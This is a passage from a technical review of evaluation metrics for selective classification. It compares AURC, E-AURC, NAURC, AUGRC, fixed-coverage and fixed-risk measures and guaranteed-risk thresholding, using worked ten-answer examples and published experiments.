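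NAURC still depends somewhat on accuracy, although Cattelan and Silva conclude that it is "insensitive to the classifier accuracy". Its definition fixes the values for the ideal and random orderings, but the values between them can change with accuracy. The informative score in the table separates right from wrong answers equally well at every accuracy, yet its NAURC is 0.50 at 95% accuracy, 0.51 at 90%, 0.53 at 70%, 0.56 at 50% and 0.68 at 10%. For models between 70% and 95% accurate, this change is small next to the fivefold change in E-AURC, and NAURC is clearly better for comparing scores across models. But a 70% and a 95% accurate model could differ by 0.03 in NAURC even if their scores separate right from wrong answers equally well. In Cattelan and Silva's tests of 84 image classifiers, NAURC still fell as accuracy rose.

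NAURC is also less stable for very accurate models, because it depends on the positions of a few errors. With a single error in 1,000 answers, it can range from 0 if the error is ranked last to 7.5 if it is ranked first. If a model makes no errors, the formula gives zero divided by zero.

### The rank weights remain

For a fixed set of answers, r and the ideal AURC are constants. Every ordering of the ten answers in the example has

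NAURC = (AURC − 0.065)/0.235,

so NAURC ranks confidence scores on the same answers exactly as AURC does. Cattelan and Silva wanted this property. They were tuning adjustable confidence scores, for example by choosing the number that divides a network's class scores before it converts them into probabilities. It makes sense to tune a score on the measure that will later judge it. If that measure were failure AUROC, tuning could favor a setting with a worse risk–coverage trade-off, since AUROC and AURC do not always improve together. The two earlier orderings with errors at ranks 3, 7 and 10 and at ranks 5, 7 and 8 both have a failure AUROC of 0.67, but their NAURCs are 0.58 and 0.43.

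The same property means that NAURC keeps AURC's heavy weight on errors near the top of the ranking. If the error at rank 4 of ordering P moves to rank 1, NAURC rises from 0.376 to 1.16, which is worse than random. Yet 13 of the 21 pairs of a correct and a wrong answer are still in the right order, giving a failure AUROC of 0.62. The new ordering would serve an operator who plans to accept very few answers badly, so the high NAURC is appropriate for that use. It would mislead someone who reads NAURC as a general measure of how well the score separates errors from correct answers.

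Traub and colleagues object to NAURC for this reason. They want a measure to improve whenever accuracy or ranking quality improves while the other stays fixed, and they want its treatment of rankings to be as easy to interpret as failure AUROC. In their view, NAURC fails both requirements because it is a linear function of AURC.

The objection about interpretation is sound, as the ordering with an error at rank 1 shows. The requirement that better accuracy should always improve the measure is less fair to NAURC, which is meant to judge confidence scores rather than whole systems. The normalization is designed to keep a random score's expected NAURC at 1 however accurate the model becomes. NAURC is therefore unsuitable for choosing a system. In the earlier example, the original system has errors at ranks 3, 7 and 10, and the new version gets the last answer right. AURC falls slightly, from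 0.201 to 0.191, but E-AURC rises from 0.136 to 0.160 and NAURC from 0.58 to 0.95, for the same reason that the failure AUROC fell.

### The accuracy-normalized score

In *Training Private Models That Know What They Don't Know*, Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues (2023) faced the problem of unequal accuracy when they studied whether differential privacy also makes a model's confidence scores worse. Differentially private training limits the update from each training example and adds noise, so that the finished model reveals little about any one example. A smaller value of the privacy parameter ε means more privacy and usually lower accuracy.

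Rabanser and colleagues measured how far each model falls short of the best accuracy–coverage curve possible given its own answers. They chose this over stopping the training of the less private models early to make all the models equally accurate. Privacy loss accumulates during training, so stopping early would have made those models more private than intended, and the models would have differed less in privacy than the experiment requires.

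If base accuracy is a, the best possible selective accuracy at coverage c is the smaller of 1 and a/c, which is what the ideal ordering achieves. A model with 70% base accuracy can therefore have at most 87.5% selective accuracy at coverage 0.8. The accuracy-normalized score is the area between this bound and the curve the model achieves:

score = ∫₀¹ [min(1, a/c) − selective accuracy at c] dc.

Selective accuracy is one minus selective risk, and the bound is one minus the risk of the ideal ordering. The gap between them is therefore the selective risk minus the ideal ordering's risk, and its average over coverage is E-AURC. For ordering P, averaging over the ten coverages gives 0.088, as before. The paper's approximation is a plain sum over coverage levels, which must be multiplied by the spacing between levels to match the integral. Despite its name, the score involves no division, and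 it depends on accuracy just as E-AURC does.

With the softmax response on CIFAR-10, the score rose from 0.019 without privacy to 0.105 at ε = 7 and 0.205 at ε = 1, and Rabanser and colleagues conclude that privacy harms selective prediction beyond the loss of accuracy. They are probably right for this dataset. A random ordering has an E-AURC of at most 0.368, so 0.205 corresponds to an NAURC of at least 0.56. The non-private network would need a base accuracy of about 96.5% for its 0.019 to correspond to an NAURC of 0.56.

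The evidence is weaker for SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, where E-AURC rose from 0.008 to 0.040. A fall in accuracy from 96% to 78% would have produced the same rise with NAURC unchanged at about 0.20. Checking this requires the base accuracies, which can be read from the full-coverage end of the published curves.

Rabanser (2025), in his thesis *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, calls the distance from the ideal curve the "selective classification gap" and separates it into five sources of error. Part of the gap comes from randomness that no confidence score can predict, which also limits how low NAURC can go. Suppose a model always answers half of the questions correctly and gets the other half right 40% of the time, with nothing to show in advance which of those answers are wrong. Its base accuracy is 70%. The best available score accepts the easy half first and then orders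 the rest at random, which gives an NAURC of 0.17. If instead every answer had the same 70% chance of being right, no score could achieve an NAURC below 1 on average. An NAURC of 0.3 may therefore be close to the best possible on one dataset and mediocre on another.

### Recognizing a relative AURC

*When should we trust the annotation?* (Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula as NAURC but calls the result "relative AURC", or relAURC. Its models identify a molecule from its mass spectrum by ranking candidates from a database. A prediction counts as correct if the true molecule is among the top K candidates, so the same model's base accuracy rises with K. For the main group of five networks, accuracy was 13% for K = 1 and 48% for K = 20.

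Raw AURC would be misleading here. For K = 1, even the ideal ordering has an AURC of about 0.60, because 87% of the predictions are wrong. One of the confidence scores Jürgens and colleagues tested is the probability of the top candidate. Its relative AURC was 0.366 for K = 1 and 0.498 for K = 20. Together with the accuracies, these values imply AURCs of about 0.70 and 0.35. So AURC halves from K = 1 to K = 20, even though the score closes less of the gap between random and ideal ordering. The change in NAURC with accuracy is unlikely to explain the higher relative AURC, since higher accuracy lowers NAURC in the table's example. A more likely reason is that the probability of the top candidate is a poor indicator of whether the true molecule is in the top 20.

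The word "relative" could reasonably refer to several ratios, which differ in their values at the ideal and random orderings. The table shows four possibilities for the ten answers of the running example.

| Ratio | Ideal ordering | Random ordering | Ordering P |
|---|---|---|---|
| (AURC − ideal)/(r − ideal), which is NAURC | 0 | 1 | 0.376 |
| 1 − NAURC, higher is better | 1 | 0 | 0.624 |
| AURC/r | 0.216 | 1 | 0.511 |
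| AURC/ideal | 1 | 4.64 | 2.37 |

If a paper reports AURC and base accuracy but gives no formula for its adjusted score, a reader can try the candidate formulas and see which one matches. With the same two numbers, a reader can also convert an ordinary error-rate AURC into E-AURC or NAURC, using the integral for the ideal area if the test set is large. A published E-AURC may need to be divided by 1,000 first.

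## Counting errors over all questions: generalized risk and AUGRC

E-AURC and NAURC rescale AURC but keep its curve, so an error near the top of the ranking keeps its heavy weight. Traub and colleagues changed the curve itself. Selective risk divides the accepted errors by the number of accepted answers. They divide by the number of all questions instead, and call the result generalized risk:

generalized risk = (1/n) Σ ℓᵢgᵢ = selective risk × coverage.

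AUGRC is the area under the curve of generalized risk against coverage. Traub and colleagues presented it at NeurIPS 2024 as a better way than AURC to compare methods.

Ordering P has ten answers, with errors at ranks 4, 8 and 10. At coverage 0.4, one of the four accepted answers is wrong, so the selective risk is 0.25. The generalized risk is 0.10, because the system accepted a wrong answer to one of the ten questions. At full coverage, both risks are 0.30.

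The generalized curve has a simpler shape than the selective one. Generalized risk never falls as coverage grows, because accepting another answer either adds an error or leaves the error count unchanged. It is also defined at coverage 0, where it is 0. If r is the base error rate, random scores give an expected curve that rises in a straight line from 0 to r, with area r/2. With the ideal ordering, the curve stays at 0 until coverage reaches the base accuracy and then rises to r, forming a triangle of area r²/2. For the ten-answer example, these areas are 0.150 and 0.045.

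### Which denominator to average

Selective risk is the probability that an answer is wrong given that the system accepted it. This is the relevant risk for a patient whose scan the system has already classified. A researcher comparing methods has not yet chosen a threshold, so the system has not accepted any cases. Traub and colleagues argue that the researcher should measure the probability that a case entering the system will end as a silent failure, meaning that the answer is wrong and the system accepts it. This joint probability has the same denominator at every threshold.

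The difference is largest when an error comes first in the ranking. At coverage 0.1, the selective risk is then 1, while the generalized risk is 0.1 because it counts one error over all ten questions. AURC gives this selective risk of 1 the same weight in its average as the error rate over all ten answers.

This is a good reason to average generalized risk, but it doesn't show that averaging selective risk is a mistake. AURC also has a coherent meaning, which Franc and colleagues give as the expected selective risk at a randomly chosen coverage. Because generalized risk is selective risk times coverage, twice the AUGRC is the average of selective risk weighted by coverage.

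The better denominator depends on whether the number of inputs or the number of accepted predictions is fixed. A hospital has a given number of scans to process, so its number of silent failures is the generalized risk times the number of scans. A company that needs 10,000 machine-labelled images and has an unlimited supply of unlabelled ones will run the system until it has accepted 10,000, so its number of bad labels is the selective risk times 10,000. Most uses of selective prediction are probably closer to the hospital case.

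Another argument for AUGRC applies when declining is penalized. Suppose each accepted error carries a penalty of 1 and each declined question a penalty of λ. The penalty per question, averaged over all coverages, is AUGRC + λ/2. The second term is the same for every system, so AUGRC ranks systems by average penalty whatever λ is.

At a single threshold, however, a system can lower its generalized risk by declining more questions. A system that declines every question has a generalized risk of zero, so the measure is of little use unless coverage is reported with it.

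### Five requirements

Traub and colleagues set out five requirements for any measure that summarizes performance over all thresholds. The last column lists which of the four older measures they say fall short on each requirement.

| Requirement | What the measure should do | Measures at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Task alignment | Respond to both accuracy and ranking quality | Failure AUROC |
| Monotonicity | Improve when one of these improves and the other stays fixed | AURC, E-AURC, NAURC, failure AUROC |
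| Ranking interpretability | Judge a ranking by how many swaps separate it from the ideal ordering, as failure AUROC does | AURC, E-AURC, NAURC |
| Score flexibility | Work with any confidence score, including one computed outside the classifier | None |
| Error flexibility | Work with losses other than right or wrong | Failure AUROC and, less clearly, AURC and E-AURC |

Failure AUROC does badly on this list mainly because it ignores accuracy. The verdict on AURC's error flexibility is the least well supported. AURC accepts any loss, and Zhou and colleagues want that flexibility for the same reason, that accuracy is often a poor measure when some classes are rare or the task is to label every pixel. The complaint is that graded losses vary more than zeros and ones, which could worsen AURC's emphasis on confident errors.

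Some less common measures also fail the requirements. The Brier score depends on both the ranking and the numerical accuracy of the probabilities, and it applies only to scores that are probabilities. Malinin and Gales had already plotted the generalized curve in 2020, calling it the error-retention curve, but a later paper by Malinin and others summarized it with a measure called F1-AUC. With the ideal ordering, F1-AUC is about 0.71 for a classifier that is 56% accurate and 0.61 for one that makes no mistakes.

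### The formula for AUGRC

If each answer is simply right or wrong, base accuracy a and failure AUROC A determine AUGRC completely:

AUGRC = (1 − A)·a·(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)².

To see why, draw two answers at random. Use the confidence of one as the threshold, and check whether the other is a silent failure at that threshold. Drawing the threshold in this way makes every coverage equally likely, so the probability of a silent failure is the area under the curve. There are two cases:

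- If the threshold answer is correct and the other is wrong, which has probability a(1 − a), the wrong answer passes if it has the higher score. That happens with probability 1 − A. This gives the first term.
- If both answers are wrong, which has probability (1 − a)², either is equally likely to have the higher score, so the checked answer passes half the time. This gives the second term.

The second term is the AUGRC of the ideal ordering, and the first is the amount that imperfect ranking adds to it. At accuracy a, AUGRC ranges from ½(1 − a)² to ½(1 − a²), which is 0.045 to 0.255 at 70% accuracy. Over all accuracies it lies between 0 and ½, and reaches ½ only if every answer is wrong.

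Traub and colleagues interpret AUGRC slightly differently, as the probability that two random answers are both wrong, or that one is wrong and has more confidence than the correct one. In either case, the more confident of the two answers is wrong. This event has probability (1 − a)² + 2a(1 − a)(1 − A), and AUGRC is half that probability.

In ordering P, 16 of the 21 pairs of a correct and a wrong answer are in the right order, so A is 0.762. The first term is 5/21 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.050 and the second is 0.045, so AUGRC is 0.095. The trapezoidal rule gives exactly the same value if the curve starts at coverage 0.

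The plain average over the ten coverages is higher, at 0.110. The cumulative numbers of errors are 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3, which add up to 11. Dividing this sum by ten gives the sum of the generalized risks, and dividing by ten again gives their average. The plain average always exceeds the formula's result by r/(2N), which is 0.015 here and at most 0.00005 with 10,000 answers.

TorchUncertainty applies the same rescaled trapezoid as for AURC, which gives a third value, 0.106, for ordering P. The number printed on the library's AUGRC plot is unreliable because, as of June 2026, the plotting code lists the selective risks from full coverage downwards but multiplies them by coverages listed upwards. The label for ordering P would therefore be 0.043, and a larger test set does not correct the mismatched order. A user of LM-Polygraph can get the plain average by switching off "normalize"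 and dividing the result by the number of answers.

Tied scores are easier to handle than with AURC. The expected generalized risk rises linearly across a tied block, so linear interpolation between the block's ends is exact.

### What an error costs at each rank

An error at rank t is among the accepted answers at N − t + 1 of the N coverages. It adds 1/N to the generalized risk each time, so its contribution to the plain average is

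(N − t + 1)/N².

For ordering P, the three contributions are 0.07, 0.03 and 0.01, which sum to 0.110. With the trapezoidal rule, each contribution is smaller by ½/N². The appendix of the October 2024 preprint by Traub and colleagues gives (N − t − 1)/N², which must be a sign error for (N − t + 1)/N². With the printed expression, an error in last place would slightly improve the score, and ordering P would have an AUGRC of 0.050. The difference is negligible on a large test set, but someone who checks a program against the printed expression on ten answers will find a mismatch.

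Moving an error up one place in the ranking raises AUGRC by 1/N², wherever the error is. With ten answers, that is an increase of 0.010. The same move raises AURC by an amount that ranges from 0.011 at the bottom of the ranking to 0.100 at the top.

On a large test set, if the weights in each metric are scaled to average 1, an error first accepted at coverage c has weight 2(1 − c) in AUGRC and −ln c in AURC. An error in the most confident answer counts about twice the average in AUGRC, however large the test set, but nearly ten times the average in AURC with 10,000 answers. The most confident tenth of answers has 19% of the total weight in AUGRC and 33% in AURC, while the less confident half has 25% in AUGRC and 15% in AURC. The weights are equal at a coverage of about 0.20, so AUGRC gives less weight than AURC to errors in the most confident fifth of answers and more to all other errors.

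### When a worse system has the better AURC

Ordering Q has errors at ranks 1, 9 and 10, and ordering S has errors at ranks 4, 5, 6 and 10. The table compares them with ordering P.

| Ordering | Base accuracy | Failure AUROC | AURC | E-AURC | NAURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.70 | 0.762 | 0.153 | 0.088 | 0.38 | 0.095 |
| Q | 0.70 | 0.667 | 0.324 | 0.259 | 1.10 | 0.115 |
| S | 0.60 | 0.625 | 0.269 | 0.156 | 0.54 | 0.170 |

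S is less accurate than Q and has a lower failure AUROC, yet its AURC, E-AURC and NAURC are all better. Q's NAURC is above 1, which means worse than random, even though its failure AUROC is well above one half. Only AUGRC ranks Q above S, in line with accuracy and failure AUROC.

The reversal comes entirely from the three lowest coverages, where Q's single error at the top gives it selective risks of 1, 0.50 and 0.33, while S has a selective risk of zero. The two are equal at coverage 0.4, and S has the higher selective risk from 0.5 onwards. An operator who accepts at least half of the answers should choose Q.

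Traub and colleagues built a similar example with 20 predictions. The first classifier has 90% accuracy and a failure AUROC of 0.5, and it assigns its highest confidence to an error. The second has 80% accuracy and a failure AUROC of 0.44. AURC is better for the second classifier (0.169 versus 0.205), while AUGRC is better for the first (0.050 versus 0.110).

AUGRC cannot fail in this way. Its rate of change with accuracy is −[a(1 − A) + A(1 − a)] and its rate of change with failure AUROC is −a(1 − a), and neither can be positive.

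Still, AURC violates the monotonicity requirement only when ranking quality is measured by failure AUROC, because failure AUROC allows several small improvements low in the ranking to offset one large mistake at the top. AURC always falls when a system corrects a wrong answer without changing its rank, or when an error drops below a correct answer. On a large test set, a measure that changes little when two neighboring answers swap places can fully meet the requirement only if it depends on accuracy and failure AUROC alone. Accepting the requirement therefore largely means accepting AUGRC's treatment of rankings.

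### The experiment on image classifiers

To find out how much the choice of measure matters in practice, Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six image datasets, using the FD-Shifts benchmark that Jäger and colleagues published in 2023. The datasets include CIFAR-10, house numbers, wildlife photographs and tissue slides. The scores include the softmax response, the entropy of the predicted class probabilities, and scores from several methods that train the network differently or run it many times.

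For each dataset they drew 500 bootstrap samples, each the size of the original test set, by picking test images at random with replacement. On each sample they averaged each measure over several training runs (five for most datasets) and ranked the 13 scores. They then averaged the ranks across samples. Changing from AURC to AUGRC altered the top three on five of the six datasets. Significance tests between pairs of scores, corrected for the number of comparisons, indicated that the ranking under each measure was stable. They conclude that the two measures favor different methods and that the changes in ranking are not due to chance in the selection of test images.

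That much is convincing, though part of the change comes from tuning. Some methods have adjustable settings, and for the main comparison the researchers chose them once by AURC and once by AUGRC. They also published rankings on the original test sets with the same settings for both measures. In those rankings, AURC and AUGRC give the same top three methods, though not always in the same order, on four of the six datasets. On the other two, CIFAR-10 and the house numbers, one new method enters the top three. Changes of order within the top three and averaging over bootstrap samples probably account for much of the rest.

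One case supports using AUGRC as a tuning criterion. On BREEDS, a dataset of everyday objects, one version of the DeepGamblers method ranked seventh by AURC when its settings were tuned using AURC, but joint first by AURC when they were tuned using AUGRC. Presumably, a few confident errors in the validation data can lead to a poor choice of settings when tuning with AURC. But this is a single case on a dataset with only two training runs, and the other methods' settings changed as well.

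The clearest example in the study compares confidence scores from DeepGamblers and Monte Carlo dropout on CIFAR-10. DeepGamblers trains a network with an extra output for declining to answer, which can serve directly as a confidence score. Monte Carlo dropout runs the network repeatedly with random parts switched off and measures how uncertain the averaged prediction is.

| CIFAR-10 | Base accuracy | Failure AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
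|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGamblers | 0.950 | 0.9340 | 0.00553 | 0.00434 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.946 | 0.9338 | 0.00535 | 0.00482 |

DeepGamblers has the worse AURC of the two methods, even though it is more accurate and its ranking quality is practically the same. Traub and colleagues trace this to a few errors made with very high confidence. Four of its 446 errors are among roughly the most confident 27% of its answers. The error count and accuracy imply a test set of about 9,000 images, so those four errors add at least 0.0006 to AURC, more than three times the gap between the methods.

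The researchers found ambiguous or mislabeled images among the most confident errors of both methods. In most of those they show, the label is "truck" and the network's prediction is "automobile". A handful of doubtful labels can therefore decide which method looks better under AURC. Among all 13 scores on this dataset, switching from AURC to AUGRC moves DeepGamblers from eighth place to third and Monte Carlo dropout from fifth to seventh.

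The experiment shows that the two measures disagree often enough to matter, but it can't show which one is right, because that depends on how people will use the system. The work is from 2024 and tested image classifiers, so it gives no direct evidence of how often the measures disagree for language models.

### Do confident errors deserve extra weight?

In medicine, a confident mistake seems worse than a hesitant one because no doctor will review it. AUGRC already accounts for this: the system accepts a top-ranked error at every threshold, so the error counts at every threshold. AURC gives such errors extra weight because it divides by a small number of accepted answers. This weight is unrelated to harm, and it is unjustified if all silent failures do equal harm.

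Some errors do more harm than others, as with missed abnormal cells and false alarms in cancer screening. The loss should reflect this difference, but when losses are unequal, the formula for AUGRC in terms of a and A no longer applies.

Extra weight on the top ranks is reasonable if the operator will accept only the safest answers. AURC provides this only roughly, because two thirds of its weight still lies outside the most confident tenth. Traub and colleagues suggest a partial AUGRC, which covers only the relevant range of coverages and can show differences that the full area hides. The table shows three orderings with a base accuracy of 0.70 and a failure AUROC of 0.667, and therefore the same AUGRC. The last two columns give the average generalized risk over part of the coverage range.

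| Errors at ranks | AURC | AUGRC | Coverage 0.1–0.3 | Coverage 0.6–1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 9, 10 (Q) | 0.324 | 0.115 | 0.100 | 0.160 |
| 3, 7, 10 | 0.201 | 0.115 | 0.033 | 0.200 |
| 5, 7, 8 | 0.166 | 0.115 | 0 | 0.240 |

Q is the worst of the three systems at low coverage and the best at high coverage. AURC mostly reflects performance at low coverage, while in AUGRC the differences cancel out. An operator with a definite coverage range in mind could not use either number to choose a system.

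A confident error may also do more harm if users see the confidence score and trust high-scoring answers more. Neither area captures this, because both use confidence only to rank the answers. The CIFAR-10 images suggest that it is better to inspect the most confident errors by hand, since they may be faulty labels or a real and dangerous weakness, and an average cannot distinguish the two.

### How AUGRC trades accuracy against ranking

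Monotonicity requires a measure to improve when accuracy or ranking quality improves. Traub and colleagues state that it leaves open how to combine the two. In AUGRC, the uniform average over coverages determines how much a gain in one counts relative to a gain in the other, and this relative weight varies from model to model.

At 70% accuracy and a failure AUROC of 0.8, one more percentage point of accuracy lowers AUGRC by 0.0038, while a gain of 0.01 in failure AUROC lowers it by 0.0021. A point of accuracy therefore lowers AUGRC about as much as a gain of 0.018 in failure AUROC. At 95% accuracy and the same failure AUROC, the equivalent gain rises to about 0.048, because one point is then a fifth of all the remaining errors. AUGRC comparisons between very accurate models therefore depend largely on accuracy.

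AUGRC also gives accuracy more weight than AURC does. A 95% accurate model with random scores and a 70% accurate model with ideally ordered scores have about the same AURC, but their AUGRCs are 0.025 and 0.045, so the 95% accurate model is clearly better by AUGRC. Yet the 70% accurate model has fewer silent failures at every coverage below about 0.74, and none up to 0.70. The 95% accurate model still has the lower average because it does so much better near full coverage, where generalized risks are largest.

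When confidence scores are compared on the same set of answers, accuracy is fixed, so AUGRC ranks them in exactly the same order as failure AUROC. The dispute over AUGRC is therefore a choice between AURC and failure AUROC.

As with AURC, subtracting the ideal area does not remove the effect of accuracy from comparisons between models. The remainder is (1 − A)·a·(1 − a). For random scores, this is 0.024 at 95% accuracy and 0.105 at 70%, more than four times as large. Traub and colleagues call the remainder a pure ranking measure, rescaled by the chance of drawing one right and one wrong answer. Undoing the rescaling leaves 1 − A, which measures the same thing as failure AUROC.

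A paper that reports AUGRC should therefore give base accuracy beside it. The reader can then recover the failure AUROC and see which of the two produced an improvement:

A = 1 − [AUGRC − ½(1 − a)²]/[a(1 − a)].

### AURC and AUGRC since 2024

The TorchUncertainty library offers both AURC and AUGRC. Its documentation describes AUGRC as a way to reduce the influence of the most confident samples, but still calls AURC "the main metric" for selective classification.

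Several recent application papers also continue to use AURC. Albzour and Lam chose it in September 2026 for cervical-cell images. Jürgens and colleagues, who work on identifying molecules, report AURC together with the coverage their system reaches at a target risk. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), which studies abstention in scientific reasoning, reports AURC and the selective risk at coverages of 0.8 and 0.9, on the grounds that those operating points are relevant in practice.

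## Measuring at a fixed coverage, a fixed risk or a fixed cost

An area averages over many thresholds, but an operator of an abstaining system has to pick one. Practical constraints often determine that choice, and then a measurement at one operating point is more useful than an area. For example, if a hospital receives 1,000 scans a day and its doctors can read 200, the classifier has to handle the other 800, so only the risk at coverage 0.8 matters. Other operators know what error rate they can tolerate, or the cost of declining a question.

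*What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) gives an invented stock-market example in which the model with the better AURC is not always the better choice. Model A is right 95% of the time and gives every prediction the same confidence. Model B is right only 40% of the time, but its confidence is 0.6 for every correct prediction and 0.4 for every wrong one. A has the far better AURC, about 0.05 against 0.23. Yet an investor who can tolerate no mistakes should use B and act on 40% of its predictions, because A carries a 5% risk at every coverage. If a 5% risk is acceptable, A is the better choice, with full coverage against 42% for B.

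Galil and colleagues recommend measuring directly at the required risk or coverage when the application dictates one.

### Risk at a fixed coverage

The simplest measurement is the selective risk at a chosen coverage, which is the height of the curve at that coverage. The table lists this risk for ordering P, which has errors at ranks 4, 8 and 10, and ordering Q, which has errors at ranks 1, 9 and 10.

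| Coverage | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective risk, P | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Selective risk, Q | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.30 |

At coverage 0.8, Q has half the risk of P, although its AURC is about twice as high (0.324 against 0.153). The hospital should therefore choose Q.

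The choice of coverage also affects how easily a test can distinguish between methods. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) reports error rates at target coverages of 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85. In one comparison, the error rates of 18 methods ranged from 0.091 to 0.103 at coverage 0.99, where every method accepts nearly the same answers. At coverage 0.90 they ranged from 0.063 to 0.108, so a benchmark that reported only the results at 0.99 would have understated how much the choice of method can matter.

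A selective classifier can be judged by how well it ranks the accepted cases instead of by its error rate on them. Pugnana and Ruggieri (2022), in *AUC-based Selective Classification*, consider credit scoring, where lenders care how well a model ranks people who will default above people who won't. They fix a minimum coverage and maximize the quality of that ranking among the accepted applicants. Their system abstains on applicants whose scores fall between two bounds and accepts the rest.

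### Coverage at a target risk

An operator who has to keep the selective risk at or below a target needs the reverse measurement, the largest coverage that meets the target. Galil and colleagues state the target as an accuracy and call the result the coverage for a selective accuracy constraint, or SAC. A constraint of 85% accuracy is the same as a target risk of 0.15.

On ordering P, the curve meets a risk target of 0.15 at coverages of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, but exceeds it from 0.4 to 0.6. The usual definition selects the highest coverage that meets the target, 0.7. A more cautious evaluator might report 0.3, the highest coverage before the curve first crosses the target, because the point at 0.7 depends on three correct answers in a row after an error. A small change in the target can also change the result substantially. Lowering the target from 0.15 to 0.14 reduces the coverage from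 0.7 to 0.3.

Sometimes no coverage meets the target risk. Q's selective risk never falls to 0.10, because its most confident answer is wrong and it makes two more mistakes before it has enough correct answers to bring the risk down that far. Its coverage at that target is therefore zero, while P's is 0.3. At a target of 0.15, Q does better, with a coverage of 0.8 against P's 0.7.

This also happens with large models. Galil and colleagues compared networks on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. EfficientNet-V2-XL had better accuracy and a better AURC than ViT-B/32-SAM, but its selective accuracy never exceeded 95% at any coverage, while ViT-B/32-SAM's did at every coverage below 50%. The best network in the study achieved 95% selective accuracy at a coverage of 80%, and 99% at 47%.

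### Choosing the threshold on held-out data

These figures describe points on a curve that the evaluator drew with the correct answers in hand. In use, the system has to decide before anyone knows the answers, so someone has to fix the threshold in advance. The usual procedure has three steps:

1. Split labelled data that played no part in training into a calibration set and a test set.
2. Choose the threshold on the calibration set. For a target coverage of 0.8, this is the score that 80% of the calibration answers reach or exceed. For a target risk, it is the lowest threshold at which the selective risk is acceptable.
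3. Apply the threshold unchanged to the test set, and report the coverage and the selective risk there, with the number of accepted answers.

Test coverage and test risk are both necessary because both can differ from their calibration values. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, aimed for a risk of 2% with a network trained on CIFAR-100. On the calibration half of about 5,000 images, their threshold gave a coverage of 20.1% and a risk of 1.19%. On the other half, the coverage was 21.3% and the risk 1.87%. These risks correspond to about 12 and 20 errors, a difference that chance could easily produce.

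Setting a threshold requires labelled data that could otherwise train the classifier. Pugnana and Ruggieri avoid this loss by cross-fitting. They train on part of the data, score the rest, and repeat until every training example has a score from a model that was not trained on it. They estimate the score bounds from these scores and train the final classifier on all the data.

If the evaluator chooses the threshold on the test set, the reported risk is too low on average. Suppose a model has a base error rate of 5% and its confidence scores are random, so the true risk is 5% at every threshold. The most confident answer is correct 95% of the time, and the 20 most confident answers are all correct 36% of the time. A search for a threshold with an observed risk of 1% or less will therefore almost always succeed at a small coverage, even though no threshold has a true risk that low. The bias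 is smaller when the accepted set is large, but the search is always biased toward points where the observed risk is low by chance.

Separating the calibration data from the test data does not protect against later changes in the data. Suppose 900 of every 1,000 accepted calibration questions are easy, with an error rate of 1%, and 100 are hard, with an error rate of 10%. The selective risk is 1.9%. If hard questions later make up half of the accepted ones, the selective risk rises to 5.5% at the same threshold. Coverage may stay the same, so the operator has to keep labelling a sample of accepted answers to detect the change, rather than monitor only the share accepted.

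### A threshold with a guaranteed risk

Jürgens and colleagues, in their work on identifying molecules, point out that choosing a threshold to match a target risk on held-out data ignores chance variation, so the risk on new data may exceed the target. If the held-out risk exactly equaled the target, about half of the thresholds chosen this way would give a risk above the target on new data. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method, selection with guaranteed risk (SGR), calculates the safety margin needed and applies it.

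The user supplies a trained classifier, a confidence score, m labelled calibration examples, a target risk r*, and a small probability δ of failure. The method then works as follows:

1. Sort the calibration examples by confidence.
2. Take the score in the middle of the range still under consideration as a trial threshold, and accept every example that scores at least as high.
3. Count the accepted examples, n, and the errors among them, k.
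4. Calculate an upper bound b on the true risk. This is the error rate at which k or fewer errors in n answers would have a probability of only δ/⌈log₂ m⌉.
5. If b is below r*, try a lower threshold to accept more. Otherwise try a higher one.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 ⌈log₂ m⌉ times, halving the range each time, and return the last threshold with its bound.

In symbols, b in step 4 solves

Σⱼ₌₀ᵏ C(n, j) bʲ(1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ/⌈log₂ m⌉,

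where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j answers from n. The division of δ pays for the repeated search. With 5,000 examples the method tries 13 thresholds, and if each bound fails with probability at most δ/13, the probability that any of them fails is at most δ.

The guarantee holds for any confidence score, however bad, but a bad score leads to low coverage or to a bound above the target. The user has to check the returned bound, because the method outputs a threshold even when no threshold it tried met the target. The target is harder to meet with a small calibration set. With 5,000 examples, r* = 0.02 and δ = 0.001, even a threshold that accepts no wrong answers must accept at least 469 answers to meet it.

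The halving search can also miss the best coverage, because it assumes that risk falls steadily as the threshold rises. On ordering P, with a target of 0.15 and plain error rates in place of the bounds, it would try coverages 0.5, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 again, then return 0.3 without testing 0.7. The loss is probably small on large, smooth curves.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet with δ = 0.001. For a 1% risk target on CIFAR-10, a network with 93.5% base accuracy had a coverage of 78.6% and a risk of 0.92% on the test half. On ImageNet, a 2% target gave a coverage of about 59% when an answer counted as correct if the true class was among the network's top five. The test risk was below the bound in all 38 results they list.

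However, their published bounds seem too tight for the stated δ. For the 2% target on CIFAR-10, the calibration figures imply about 68 errors among 4,241 accepted images. The formula then gives a bound of about 0.025, but the table lists 0.0199, which would correspond to a failure probability of about 4% at a single threshold. The proof is unaffected, but the coverages are probably too optimistic for a 99.9% guarantee. With the formula's bound, the calibration figures would support a 2% guarantee at a coverage between 78% and 85%, instead of the 84.8% in the table.

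Jürgens and colleagues applied the method with the same δ and again found test risks below every target. Their results show how much a guarantee can reduce coverage when the base error rate is high. The true molecule was missing from the top 20 candidates for about 52% of spectra, and the system had to decline at least 13% of spectra to meet even a target risk of 50%. When only the top candidate counted, the method could guarantee useful error rates for a small subset of spectra at most.

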